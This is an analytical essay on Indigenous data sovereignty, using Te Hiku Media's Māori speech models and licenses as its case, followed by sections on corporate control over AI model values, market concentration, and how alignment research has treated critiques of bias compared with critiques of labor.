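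Collective benefit means that Indigenous nations can use the data themselves, such as to make policy or judge public services. Authority to control means that Indigenous Peoples write the rules for their data and take part in decisions about data that others hold. Responsibility means that anyone working with the data must build a respectful relationship with the people it came from and invest in their skills. Ethics requires that Indigenous Peoples themselves assess the benefits, harms and possible future uses. Carroll and colleagues want institutions to meet all four principles, so a free tool for Māori schools would not make up for taking the recordings without permission.

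Their definition of Indigenous data is broad, covering knowledge about land and the environment, information about individuals, such as health records, and information about a people as a whole, such as oral histories. A developer could not realistically seek permission for every news article that mentions a tribe. CARE is more workable for archives and language collections, where a developer can identify the people concerned.

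Carroll and colleagues meant CARE to complement the FAIR principles for sharing scientific data, which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable (usable with other data and software) and reusable. FAIR deals with the condition of the data, and CARE adds concern for the people it came from and the purpose of using it. A university could make recordings of Māori elders FAIR by labeling them well and putting them in a public repository for anyone to reuse, without asking the elders' tribe. If the tribe's radio station instead kept the recordings on cassettes in a locked box, the tribe would control them, but few of its members could benefit.

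Copyright and privacy law do not give the tribe this authority. Copyright belongs to whoever made or acquired a particular work or recording. A radio station can use it to object to copying, but it expires, and it doesn't cover a language or a story that a tribe has told for centuries. Privacy law protects identifiable individuals, usually only while they are alive. A woman can consent to the use of a recording of her reciting her ancestry, even though hundreds of her relatives share those ancestors. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognizes a collective right to control and protect oral traditions, but it is not a treaty, and a tribe cannot simply sue an AI company for ignoring it.

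### How Te Hiku Media collected Māori speech

Te Hiku belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand and has archived its broadcasts since 1990. At a 2013 meeting, elders agreed that the station should move into digital media. According to the station's article *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region, so an archive in one building would not reach most of them. Te Hiku built its own website and later an app because large platforms ask users to sign over some rights to what they upload.

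The archive includes about 1,000 hours of speech from native speakers, some of them born in the late 19th century, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Transcribing the recordings by hand was slow, so the station decided to build speech recognition software. Staff first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud. The software also needed to learn from children, middle-aged people and second-language speakers, so Te Hiku ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori"). In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labeled speech.

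The usual measure of speech recognition software is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27% to 10% on its own test sentences. Over the same period, the station increased its training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours and switched to a newer type of model, so the extra data may explain only part of the improvement. NVIDIA, which supplied chips and software for the project, reports 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

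Large technology companies then tried to buy the rights to the data, and Te Hiku refused, as Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*. Te Hiku's leaders feared that companies would sell the language back to Māori, as had happened with their land.

Te Hiku Media also makes an economic argument in its license, that colonization held back Māori people's ability to innovate and that most of them lack the resources to benefit from openly available tools. If everyone may use a dataset, the people with the most computers and engineers will gain the most from it. This is a good argument against unconditional release, though free data would also help a Māori developer who couldn't afford to pay for it.

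### What the license allows

Te Hiku calls its terms a kaitiakitanga license, after the Māori word for guardianship. The station acts as guardian of the recordings and does not claim to own them. It promises to follow Māori custom, respect the authority of the people the data came from, and return any benefit to them. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, a presentation by Te Hiku's chief technology officer (Mahelona, 2022), adds the aim of building Māori technical skills.

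Writing a license was a compromise, because a license normally presupposes an owner, and McGill Library's *Indigenous Rights and Data Sovereignty*, a report on a talk by Mahelona, explains that ownership is not a traditional Māori concept. But without a license, a corporation might have found the data easier to take.

Each of Te Hiku Media's products has its own terms. People who use Rongo, its pronunciation app, let Te Hiku Media improve its models with their recordings, but only for purposes that fit the license's values and help to revive the language. Users of Kaituhi, its transcription service, remain guardians of whatever they upload, but they may not use Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or language models. According to Kukutai (2024), outside software that connects to Te Hiku Media's speech tools also may not be used for surveillance or tracking. Anyone else can request access, and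 Te Hiku Media decides according to Māori custom.

The ban on building datasets prevents a large company from using Te Hiku's transcripts as cheap training material, but it also prevents a Māori graduate student from training on them without permission. Te Hiku can make exceptions, so the license's value to Māori developers depends on how often and how fairly it grants them. Te Hiku also reserves the right to revise what it calls a "living license". This lets it respond to new technology, but contributors have to trust that later versions will keep the promises they relied on.

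### A community model and a scraped one

OpenAI trained Whisper, a general speech recognition model, on 680,000 hours of audio that it found online with transcripts, according to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022). *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. OpenAI used software to identify the language of each recording, so some of that audio may not be Māori.

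On FLEURS, a public multilingual test, Whisper's best version had a word error rate of 38.5% in Māori and 4.2% in English. Te Hiku's 10% in Māori is much lower, but it comes from a different test. Te Hiku compiled the sentences for that test itself and knew what kind of speech its users needed, whereas Whisper had not trained on any FLEURS recordings. A fair comparison would have both models transcribe the same recordings. Newer models may also do better than Whisper did. Still, the published figures show that a small station could build a useful model without scraping. Te Hiku also had more hours of training audio than the Māori total reported for Whisper, although some of its 5,000 hours were probably English.

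In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) criticized Whisper on behalf of Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project. According to Best of AI's summary of the post, they also trained Whisper further on their own data, which made it much more accurate, but said that for ethical reasons they would not use it in a product. If the summary is right, good Māori recordings were scarcer than good model designs, and a company that wants those recordings has a reason to negotiate.

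### From collection to later use

Willison (2023) quotes on his blog three questions that Papa Reo's team asks about models like Whisper: where the developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release the result openly. To get good answers, a community would need some control at every stage of a model's production.

| Stage | What a community could require | How control can fail |
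|---|---|---|
| Collection | Speakers know the purpose and can refuse | A company scrapes a public copy |
| License | Permitted uses, and a procedure for new ones | Someone who never accepted the terms has the data |
| Mixing | Labels that stay attached to the data | The source disappears in a merged dataset |
| Training | Approval of the model's purpose and design | Nobody can take the contribution back out |
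| Release | Testing by speakers, who can delay a version | The developer cannot recall published copies |
| Later use | Limits on uses, and a share of the benefits | Other people adapt the model for any purpose |

Scraping defeats a tribe's control over its data at the point of collection. A grandson who posts his grandmother's story on a video site may have accepted the site's terms, but his tribe has not, and neither he nor the tribe has agreed to AI training. A community license is little help because it works as a contract and binds only people who accept it. The tribe may have to fall back on copyright, which varies by country. Japan, for example, allows much copying for machine learning without permission. The tribe would also need to discover the copying, which is difficult if the developer keeps its training data secret.

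Mixing texts into a training set makes their sources harder to trace. Developers preparing web pages for pretraining usually keep the main text and discard the rest, which can include a notice about permitted use. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech AI, recommends Traditional Knowledge Labels, which tell users about a community's continuing authority over its material. These labels work only if developers preserve and obey them. *IKTRACE* (2026) presents software that identifies Indigenous knowledge in academic papers. Similar software could help a developer set such text aside until somebody has asked permission, but it could also help a less careful company find more of it.

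Once a model has been trained on a contribution, the contribution is nearly impossible to return. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in response to examples from every source, so there is no separate set of Māori weights for the developer to hand back. The reliable way to remove a contribution is to train again without it. For Whisper, that would mean repeating the training on nearly all of its 680,000 hours of audio to remove about 0.2%, by Chandran's figure. Methods known as machine unlearning require less computation because they alter the finished model, but they often hide material without fully removing it, and further training can bring it back.

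A more practical approach is to keep the community's contribution separate from the start. A report from the University of Waikato on building a Māori language model describes low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Developers normally use this method to save money, but it also lets a community keep the extra weights on its own computers and delete them. The method doesn't remove any Māori text that the original model's developer had already scraped.

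Te Hiku's team has shown how speakers can control a release. In the Far North, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h" but still write "wh". A new version of the station's model had a lower word error rate overall but no longer transcribed this sound reliably. It transcribed *whakamua* (forward) as *haka mua*, which makes no sense. Leoni and colleagues suspected that 930 extra hours of English had made the model worse at the dialect. The team held the model back and fixed the problem by adding about 90 hours of regionally varied speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages.

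The same arrangement could apply to a chatbot. Speakers would help write the rating guide and decide whether the chatbot's Māori is good enough. A company that looked only at the average score would have released Te Hiku's faulty version, but local speakers knew that the error was more serious than the average score reflected.

Even a willing developer has limited power to remove a language from a model it has released openly. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed in *Māori language governance & removal* that OpenAI work with Māori and then retrain and re-release Whisper without their language. A commenter replied that this version handled only English and pointed to the multilingual one. Retraining would keep Māori out of later versions, but people who had already downloaded Whisper could keep using the version they had.

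A guardian can more easily enforce terms for later use while it still holds the only copy. A media release published by RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, sets such terms for one group of recordings. Nobody may rebroadcast or reuse the recordings except as agreed, and a review must check how well the transcription tools handle dialects and names that are no longer in use.

### African licenses and newer proposals

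Two African licenses have similar aims but rely more on fixed categories of user. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which legal researchers at the University of Pretoria helped develop, gives users in Africa and other developing countries terms close to those of an ordinary open license, but requires users elsewhere to share the benefits. The Esethu framework, which researchers published in 2025 with a collection of isiXhosa speech, also favors African users and aims to use money from outside commercial users to create more language data.

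Fixed categories are easier to administer than Te Hiku's case-by-case decisions, and they let a small company know in advance what it may do. But they give speakers less authority, because a user who meets the conditions does not need to ask. A user's location can be a poor guide to who benefits, since an American company might use the data through an office in Nairobi. These licenses are better suited to languages with millions of speakers, for which no single tribe or station could approve every use. They have the same weakness as Te Hiku's license if a company scrapes the data or trains a model on it and cannot undo the training.

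*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* combines several of these ideas. It calls for community licenses with a veto over high-stakes commercial uses, and for royalties or a requirement to spend license fees on reviving the language. It also recommends testing models on computers that the community controls, so that researchers can compare accuracy without collecting everyone's recordings in one place. Such tests would allow the missing comparison between Whisper and Te Hiku's model. The survey presents these proposals as future work and urges researchers to move beyond advocacy.

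### Who speaks for a language?

Authority to control requires someone who can grant or refuse permission, and Carroll and colleagues leave each people to decide who that is. They distinguish Indigenous nations, which hold rights as peoples, from nonprofits and businesses, which have no sovereignty of their own. Te Hiku is a charity, but it belongs to five tribes whose trustees oversee it, so its authority is clearest for recordings of those tribes' elders.

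Te Hiku has a weaker claim to speak for the language as a whole. Nearly 890,000 people reported Māori ethnicity in the 2023 census, according to the University of Waikato, and the Kōrero Māori recordings came from around the country. A contributor from the far south could reasonably ask why an organization of northern tribes should decide how her recording is used. The best answer is that she accepted the license when she took part. Her acceptance settles the use of her own recording, but it does not entitle Te Hiku to refuse on behalf of Māori who never contributed.

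Māori experts also disagree about what a license should look like. In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, Taiuru (2021) argues that discussions of the subject have relied on European views of Māori society and on licenses that contradict Māori sovereignty. He proposes five alternatives that all build on Te Hiku's original license.

Members of one tribe can disagree too. One person might want to give a company recordings of her everyday speech so that its chatbot learns her dialect, while her cousin wants their language kept out of the model entirely. CARE does not settle whose wishes should prevail. A sensible rule would let individuals decide about their own ordinary conversation and the tribe decide about genealogies and ceremonial knowledge, although a family story could belong in either group. Without such a rule, a company could find one willing member and present her consent as the community's.

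### Does control leave a language badly served?

Withholding data can harm the people it is meant to protect. Te Hiku concedes in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* that communities afraid of exploitation sometimes keep knowledge even from their own members, which interrupts its passage from one generation to the next. The station therefore does not want its data to sit unused.

How much a language community gives up depends on the kind of tool. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that researchers Keegan and Eng built from less than eight hours of good recordings. The voice was effective, and its software can run on a local computer without an internet connection. A community can build a tool like this without giving its archive to anyone.

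A chatbot needs far more text than a transcription or speech tool, and the University of Waikato's report describes a shortage of Māori text that developers could ethically use. If companies left Māori out of their models, speakers would have to use English with the most capable chatbots, which would put more pressure on a language that English has already displaced. Including Māori badly could also do harm, because learners may copy a chatbot's mistakes and later models may train on them. The trade-off between control and coverage is therefore much harsher for chatbots than for transcription or speech tools.

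Some researchers have built on OpenAI's Whisper, a compromise that Te Hiku rejected. *Mai Ho`omāuna i ka `Ai* (Chaparala, Zarrella et al., 2024) added a separate language model, trained on about 1.5 million words of Hawaiian text, to help choose between Whisper's possible transcriptions. The improvement was small but statistically significant. Hawaiian speakers could in principle control the added model, but not the audio that OpenAI had already used.

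Few communities could copy Te Hiku's approach without help. The station had an archive going back more than 30 years, eight powerful NVIDIA chips, and seven years of government funding from 2020. NVIDIA reports that Native Hawaiian and Mohawk groups have started similar projects. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Te Hiku's plan to let smaller language communities build their own tools. Until they can, a community that turns down a company's offer may have no tool.

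## Who decides which values widely used models follow?

As far as public documents show, the companies that develop the most widely used chatbots also choose the values those chatbots follow. Users can switch between companies' models but rarely have a say in any model's rules. How much this matters depends partly on what else the companies control.

### Four kinds of control

A company can have power over AI by controlling the chips and cloud computing that every large model needs. It can own a frontier model, one of the most capable available, which lets it retrain the model or switch it off. It can write the principles and rating instructions that shape a model's behavior. It can also control the search engines, office software and apps where people come across a model.

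Different companies may hold these powers. Anthropic trains Claude and writes its principles, but depends on Amazon and Google for computing power and investment. Google runs a cloud business, trains Gemini and sets its guidelines, and has put it into Google Search.

Only the rules directly determine a model's values, while the other kinds of control give leverage over whoever writes the rules. In early 2025, OpenAI was paying Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for services and owed it a fifth of its revenue, according to AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*. Those terms concern money and technology, not how ChatGPT should answer a question about abortion, but a company that depends so heavily on one supplier would find it hard to refuse if the supplier asked for a change.

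### How concentrated is each layer?

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared parts of the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which antitrust authorities use to measure concentration:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … )

Each s is one firm's share of the market, written as a fraction. A market split equally among four firms scores 10,000 × 4 × 0.25² = 2,500. If one firm grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the score rises to 5,200, although there are still four firms. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. In this example, that number falls from four to just under two. US agencies consider a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated.

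| Market, as of July 2026 | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models on OpenRouter | 19% (largest firm) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three combined) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three combined) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
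| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

For AI chips themselves, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, about 86%, which alone would put the index near 7,400. He concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on models, the least concentrated layer.

The evidence for this is strong for chips but weaker for models. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, so its figures leave out people who use the ChatGPT app or see Gemini's answers in a Google search. Akimitsu calls the figure a proxy for the model market. If one chatbot had 60% of the public's conversations, that share alone would add 3,600 to the index, twice the agencies' threshold.

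Measuring each layer separately can also hide connections between them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that seemingly rival models may depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform.

Akimitsu has no index for distribution, which the AI Now Institute thinks matters more as models become cheaper and more alike. When DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell nearly 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. One day's trading is weak evidence, but cheap models do help companies that already have an audience. A US court found in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, and Google added Gemini to its search engine while the court was still considering remedies. ChatGPT is the main counterexample, since OpenAI attracted hundreds of millions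 of users without owning an older platform.

He doesn't measure rule-writing either. Counting rulebooks would reveal little, because several companies can write separate rulebooks that say much the same thing.

### What developers disclose about their rules

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. For each family, he tried to answer ten questions, including what the model's objectives were, who chose them, which took priority when they conflicted and how the company collected human preferences. The documents covered releases up to GPT-5 in August 2025.

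All six families aimed for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. These goals come from a 2021 paper by researchers at Anthropic, who said they chose them partly because they are "simple and memorable". Five companies on two continents therefore share a framework that one of them devised as a starting point for experiments.

The shared framework still leaves each company a lot of discretion. Google wanted Gemini's answers to reflect "authoritative consensus", so somebody has to decide which authorities count. Anthropic based some of Claude's principles on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The companies can also differ over which goal takes priority when two conflict. For example, someone who asks how much of a medicine is dangerous might be a worried parent or thinking of suicide, and a helpful answer to one could harm the other.

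The documents said little about such conflicts. Meta told the people writing example answers for Llama 2 to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic response. Chalkidis found no order of priority for Gemma or Qwen. Google said safety was a particular focus for Gemini but did not explain how it enforced this.

For Llama, Gemma and Qwen, he found no statement of who had chosen the objectives. Google named two internal groups that reviewed Gemini, but did not say that these groups set its goals. The early papers from OpenAI and Anthropic were more open about this. Anthropic's researchers wrote that researchers alone should not make such decisions, and suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could oversee them. The companies' later documents did not return to the issue.

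Companies also disclosed less about their data over time. OpenAI's 2022 paper was the only one to share its full rating guide, and Anthropic was the only company to publish preference data for its model family, about 160,000 comparisons. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and released none. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain how the companies used human preference data. Project Lily shows that OpenAI was still paying hundreds of people to rate answers in 2026.

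Chalkidis calls the result "corporate alignment", because companies choose goals that suit their products and may not suit society. The documents he cites describe almost no role for outsiders, but this supports a slightly weaker conclusion, since a company could have consulted people without writing about it. He also suggests more innocent reasons for the omission, such as a shift of attention to new capabilities and greater use of AI feedback.

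### Have later disclosures changed the picture?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including some on data, labor and computing. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped disclosing how much computing it used for training.

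IBM scored 95, so secrecy is not technically necessary. All three of the top companies, including IBM, sell mainly to businesses, which may be better placed than individual users to demand information. However, Wan and colleagues also found that companies scored higher when they prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers.

Developers have disclosed more about the rules themselves. Chalkidis worked mainly from research papers, technical reports and system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release), so he gives little weight to standalone rulebooks. OpenAI has published one, the Model Spec, since 2024. It ranks the company's rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026.

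These rulebooks fill part of the gap that Chalkidis found, because users can compare a chatbot's answers with the company's stated priorities. They do much less to spread authority, since the companies write the rules and can revise them on their own. Public input has been limited to efforts such as an experimental constitution based on the views of about 1,000 Americans.

### Can better alignment make its owners stronger?

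These facts lead to an argument that better alignment could increase the power of the companies that develop AI:

1. Successful alignment makes a model do what someone intends.
2. A few companies supply the intentions for widely used models.
3. Better alignment therefore strengthens those companies, unless other people can set or contest the intentions.

The first step is close to a definition, but the "someone" may be the user. When a tenant asks a chatbot for help with a letter to her landlord, a well-aligned model does what she wants, and the company's wishes have little effect. They matter more for which legal sources the chatbot relies on and whether it suggests joining a tenants' union. A slight bias in those choices could influence many people without any of them noticing.

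The claim about the companies fits the documents on who writes the rules, but companies don't intend every value their models have. Chalkidis cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that aligned models tended to reflect the views of liberal, well-educated, high-income Americans, while the views of models without alignment training were closer to those of moderate, lower-income groups. Alignment training seems to have moved the models toward one part of society, though not necessarily because a company wanted that. If raters introduced the bias by accident, better alignment might reduce it.

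The conclusion follows only if a company also gains something from a more obedient model, and it does gain reliability. Without such a model, applying a policy to millions of conversations would take thousands of employees, who might misunderstand it, object to it or leak it to a journalist. A well-aligned model follows the policy cheaply and consistently. Some AI safety researchers worry about coups for the same reason.

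However, poor alignment would not give the public any of this power. A chatbot that ignores its developer's rules on medical advice does not start following rules that patients have chosen. Better alignment methods can also serve anyone with the authority to use them, including a community that trains its own model. The argument is therefore a good reason to share control over the rules, but not to oppose alignment research.

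Marciniak offers a way to tell when a company's choices amount to "private governance" and threaten people's rights. The danger is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and people have no effective way to get them reviewed. A city office that has adapted its records, security and staff training to one provider can't replace it as easily as someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can. Residents who depend on that office may not know which model it uses.

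### What limits the companies?

Customers can stop using a model, and large ones can bargain with its developer. Businesses that build on a model can also add their own instructions within the developer's limits. But a business will usually bargain for its own interests, which may conflict with the public's. For example, an employer might want a hiring tool that reveals little to applicants, who are not the developer's customers.

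Competition discourages companies from annoying their users, who can switch to another chatbot. It is less likely to protect people who don't choose the product, such as those who produced its training data. Competition can also reward the wrong qualities. If users prefer a chatbot that flatters them, a company that trains its chatbot to be frank could lose customers.

The law can forbid some choices and require companies to explain others. European law already restricts dominant platforms and how companies use personal data. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is a limited check on companies because it binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Marciniak explains that a company's decision does not automatically give a user a claim under the Charter. The EU's AI Act will require some organizations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights,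 but these organizations may know little about how the developer chose the model's values.

Staff have the most direct influence, because they write the rules and carry out the training. A company would struggle to train a model if enough of its researchers refused. Yet employees at Google and elsewhere have had little success changing how their companies use technology. Even if they succeeded, a few hundred researchers would not represent the public. Their leverage would also shrink if AI systems took over more of the training work.

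### Are fewer developers easier to oversee?

A regulator can inspect three laboratories more easily than 300. Akimitsu cites a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, who argue that computing power is a good target for governance because governments can detect it, measure it and deny access to it, and because very few companies produce it. On this view, breaking up the industry or spreading its technology could make dangerous development harder to stop.

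The AI Now Institute takes almost the opposite view. In its main report on the subject, *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) want people to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. The report argues that large technology companies turned their advantages in data, computing and money into control over AI, which left new companies dependent on them. CoreWeave, for example, a cloud company that was supposed to ease the shortage of computing, relied almost entirely on large technology companies such as Microsoft for its business.

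To reduce this power, the AI Now Institute proposes breaking up large companies, strengthening unions, investing in public goods and setting firm legal limits on harmful uses of AI. It also wants governments to stop letting the industry evaluate itself.

The report is persuasive about dependence on cloud companies but less reliable about the market. Its list of key players leaves out Chinese developers, whose open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. It also described OpenAI as unlikely to make much money from ChatGPT's users, but OpenAI's revenue has since grown several times over. That mistake does not weaken the case against concentration, because profits make a company harder to challenge.

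The small number of companies has not so far made them open to scrutiny. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues placed all five in their middle group, which averaged 36 out of 100. A regulator has fewer companies to inspect in a small industry, but it still needs the legal power to inspect them and enough independence to use that power. Market power can threaten that independence because it gives a company the money and the motive to influence politics.

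The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different layers. A government could monitor the few companies that make advanced chips and also require model developers to let outsiders help write the rules their models follow. Breaking up Google, on the other hand, might weaken its control over distribution without giving the public any say over Gemini's principles, since the new companies could each write their own in private.

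### Do open-weight models spread control?

The developer of an open-weight model lets other people download the weights and run the model themselves. The developer can no longer switch off those copies or change their rules. People with the necessary skills can retrain the model to follow different values, as Jacaranda Health did when it adapted Llama 2 to Swahili.

Retraining a model can also take far less computing than building one. Teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions took less than 2% as much computing as pretraining it. If that ratio is even roughly typical, the concentration of computing power restricts who can create a capable model much more than who can change the values of an existing one. This is the best argument for open weights as a remedy.

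Open weights help people less if they only want to use a chatbot. Most people lack the equipment to run a large model, so they would use it through a company that hosts it and chooses its instructions. That company may rent its computers from one of the three firms that hold 63% of the cloud market. Writing about DeepSeek, the AI Now Institute argued that cheaper models might not weaken those firms either, because lower prices could lead people to use AI more.

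Companies that release open models may also disclose little about them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 out of 100 in the transparency index, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release open models, averaged 81. A group that retrains a poorly documented model may not know what its original raters rewarded, and could keep some of those raters' preferences without realizing it.

Control over new open models may also remain concentrated in a few countries. In 2025, Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample, and American ones released 68. His index of concentration by developer's country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026, a level equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares. A school in Brazil can download a Chinese model and rewrite its rules. If the developer stops releasing new versions, the school can keep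 its copy but will need another company's model once that copy becomes outdated.

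## How much have alignment researchers taken up, compared with critiques of bias?

Alignment researchers have taken up critiques of biased outputs much further than any critique of how AI is produced. They have definitions of bias, datasets for finding it, scores for comparing models and methods for reducing it. Their work on production is uneven. Some researchers have tried ways for outsiders to influence a model's values, and a few have begun to study raters' circumstances, but there is little sign of work on the terms under which companies collect training text. This attention to bias may not last, because the largest companies seem to publish less about it than they once did.

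### From complaint to score

A complaint about bias becomes a research problem once somebody defines it precisely enough to measure. Suppose a hiring model recommends 30 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants. One definition of fairness between groups compares these rates directly:

gap = P(recommended | man) − P(recommended | woman) = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10

Another definition compares only the qualified applicants. If 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified, and the model recommends only qualified applicants, it recommends 60% of the qualified men and 80% of the qualified women. By this definition, the model appears to disadvantage men. Researchers who disagree about which definition is right can still calculate both.

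They also need examples to test. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit *Gender Shades* compared how accurately commercial software classified the gender of people with lighter and darker skin, and found the most mistakes for darker-skinned women. For language models, CrowS-Pairs supplies pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which is more stereotypical. OpenAI's researchers scored InstructGPT on such pairs by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two sentences:

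H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the first sentence's share of the combined probability. A model with no preference scores 1, and one that favors either sentence 90% to 10% scores about 0.47. The researchers treated a lower score as a sign of more bias. Oddly, InstructGPT scored worse when the researchers told it to be respectful, perhaps because the instruction made it more certain of its answers in general. The score was crude, but other researchers could criticize it and propose a better one.

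Researchers can also use a score to test remedies. They can rebalance the training data, penalize the gap between groups during training, or rewrite the guide that raters follow, and then measure again.

Critiques of production could follow a similar route, as Fairwork's scores for platforms show. But Fairwork is not part of alignment research, and it scores the platforms rather than the laboratories that buy workers' ratings through them.

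### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

The labor and data critiques have a larger academic audience in AI ethics than in AI safety, so they might reach alignment researchers more easily if the two communities worked together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often the two collaborate in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences cover general machine learning or language technology, and three specialize in ethics, fairness or security. Roytburg and Miller searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

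Only 9.5% of those papers matched keywords from both lists. The rest divided almost equally between safety and ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community.

The divide is less clear than it appears from that figure, because 51% of these authors were mixed, meaning their papers matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. These are consistent with the overall 83.1% only if every author belongs to one side or the other. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side, but they do not explain which.

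The keywords add to the uncertainty. The safety list includes "testing", so an ethics paper that mentions testing a fairness method could count as mixed. It also includes "human feedback", so a paper about the pay of RLHF raters could count as pure safety. The ethics list includes "labor rights" and "digital colonialism" but has no term for annotation work.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship steps separate two researchers. Within five steps, they could connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they assigned those labels at random. But they could connect only 15.0% of pairs with two ethics authors. Ethics researchers have few connections to each other as well as to safety researchers, so a division between the communities explains only part of the distance.

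The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, because a few people write with a great many others and would connect almost any two groups.

The study also leaves out preprints, journals, company reports and forum posts, so it misses some of the places where alignment researchers publish first. A larger sample would still not measure uptake, because co-authorship is a poor sign of it. An alignment researcher could read about Sama's workers in Kenya and change her rating guide without writing a paper with an ethicist. Two researchers from different communities could write a paper on gender bias that has nothing to do with labor. When Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared benchmark, their example combines resistance to jailbreaking (tricking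 a model into breaking its rules) with fairness between groups. Both are properties of a model's outputs, so closer collaboration might not increase the uptake of critiques of how AI is produced.

### Is research on bias declining?

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined what researchers study, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. A language model then used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of eight categories, including alignment, testing, and ethics and bias.

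They found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing and gave less attention to bias. They even say that only academic researchers now give attention to ethics and bias. Companies took up bias when they were building their first chatbots but may since have dropped it. If so, it is too simple to say, as people usually do, that the field absorbed critiques of bias and ignored those about labor.

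Some of the decline may come from how Strauss and colleagues counted papers. They assigned each paper to a single category, and they observe that companies now often treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be dealt with before release. A paper that takes this approach could count as alignment. They also excluded system cards, so bias tests that a company published only there would not be counted. Companies may also be publishing less research of every kind, as Google DeepMind did between 2023 and 2024. The word "only" is probably too strong, because the chart of paper numbers omits categories with fewer than ten papers.

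The dataset is missing at least one major paper, the main InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations and tested for bias. All of Anthropic's papers in the dataset had about 8,100 citations combined. The evidence for a decline in published research is therefore only suggestive, and little can be inferred from it about whether companies still check their models for bias.

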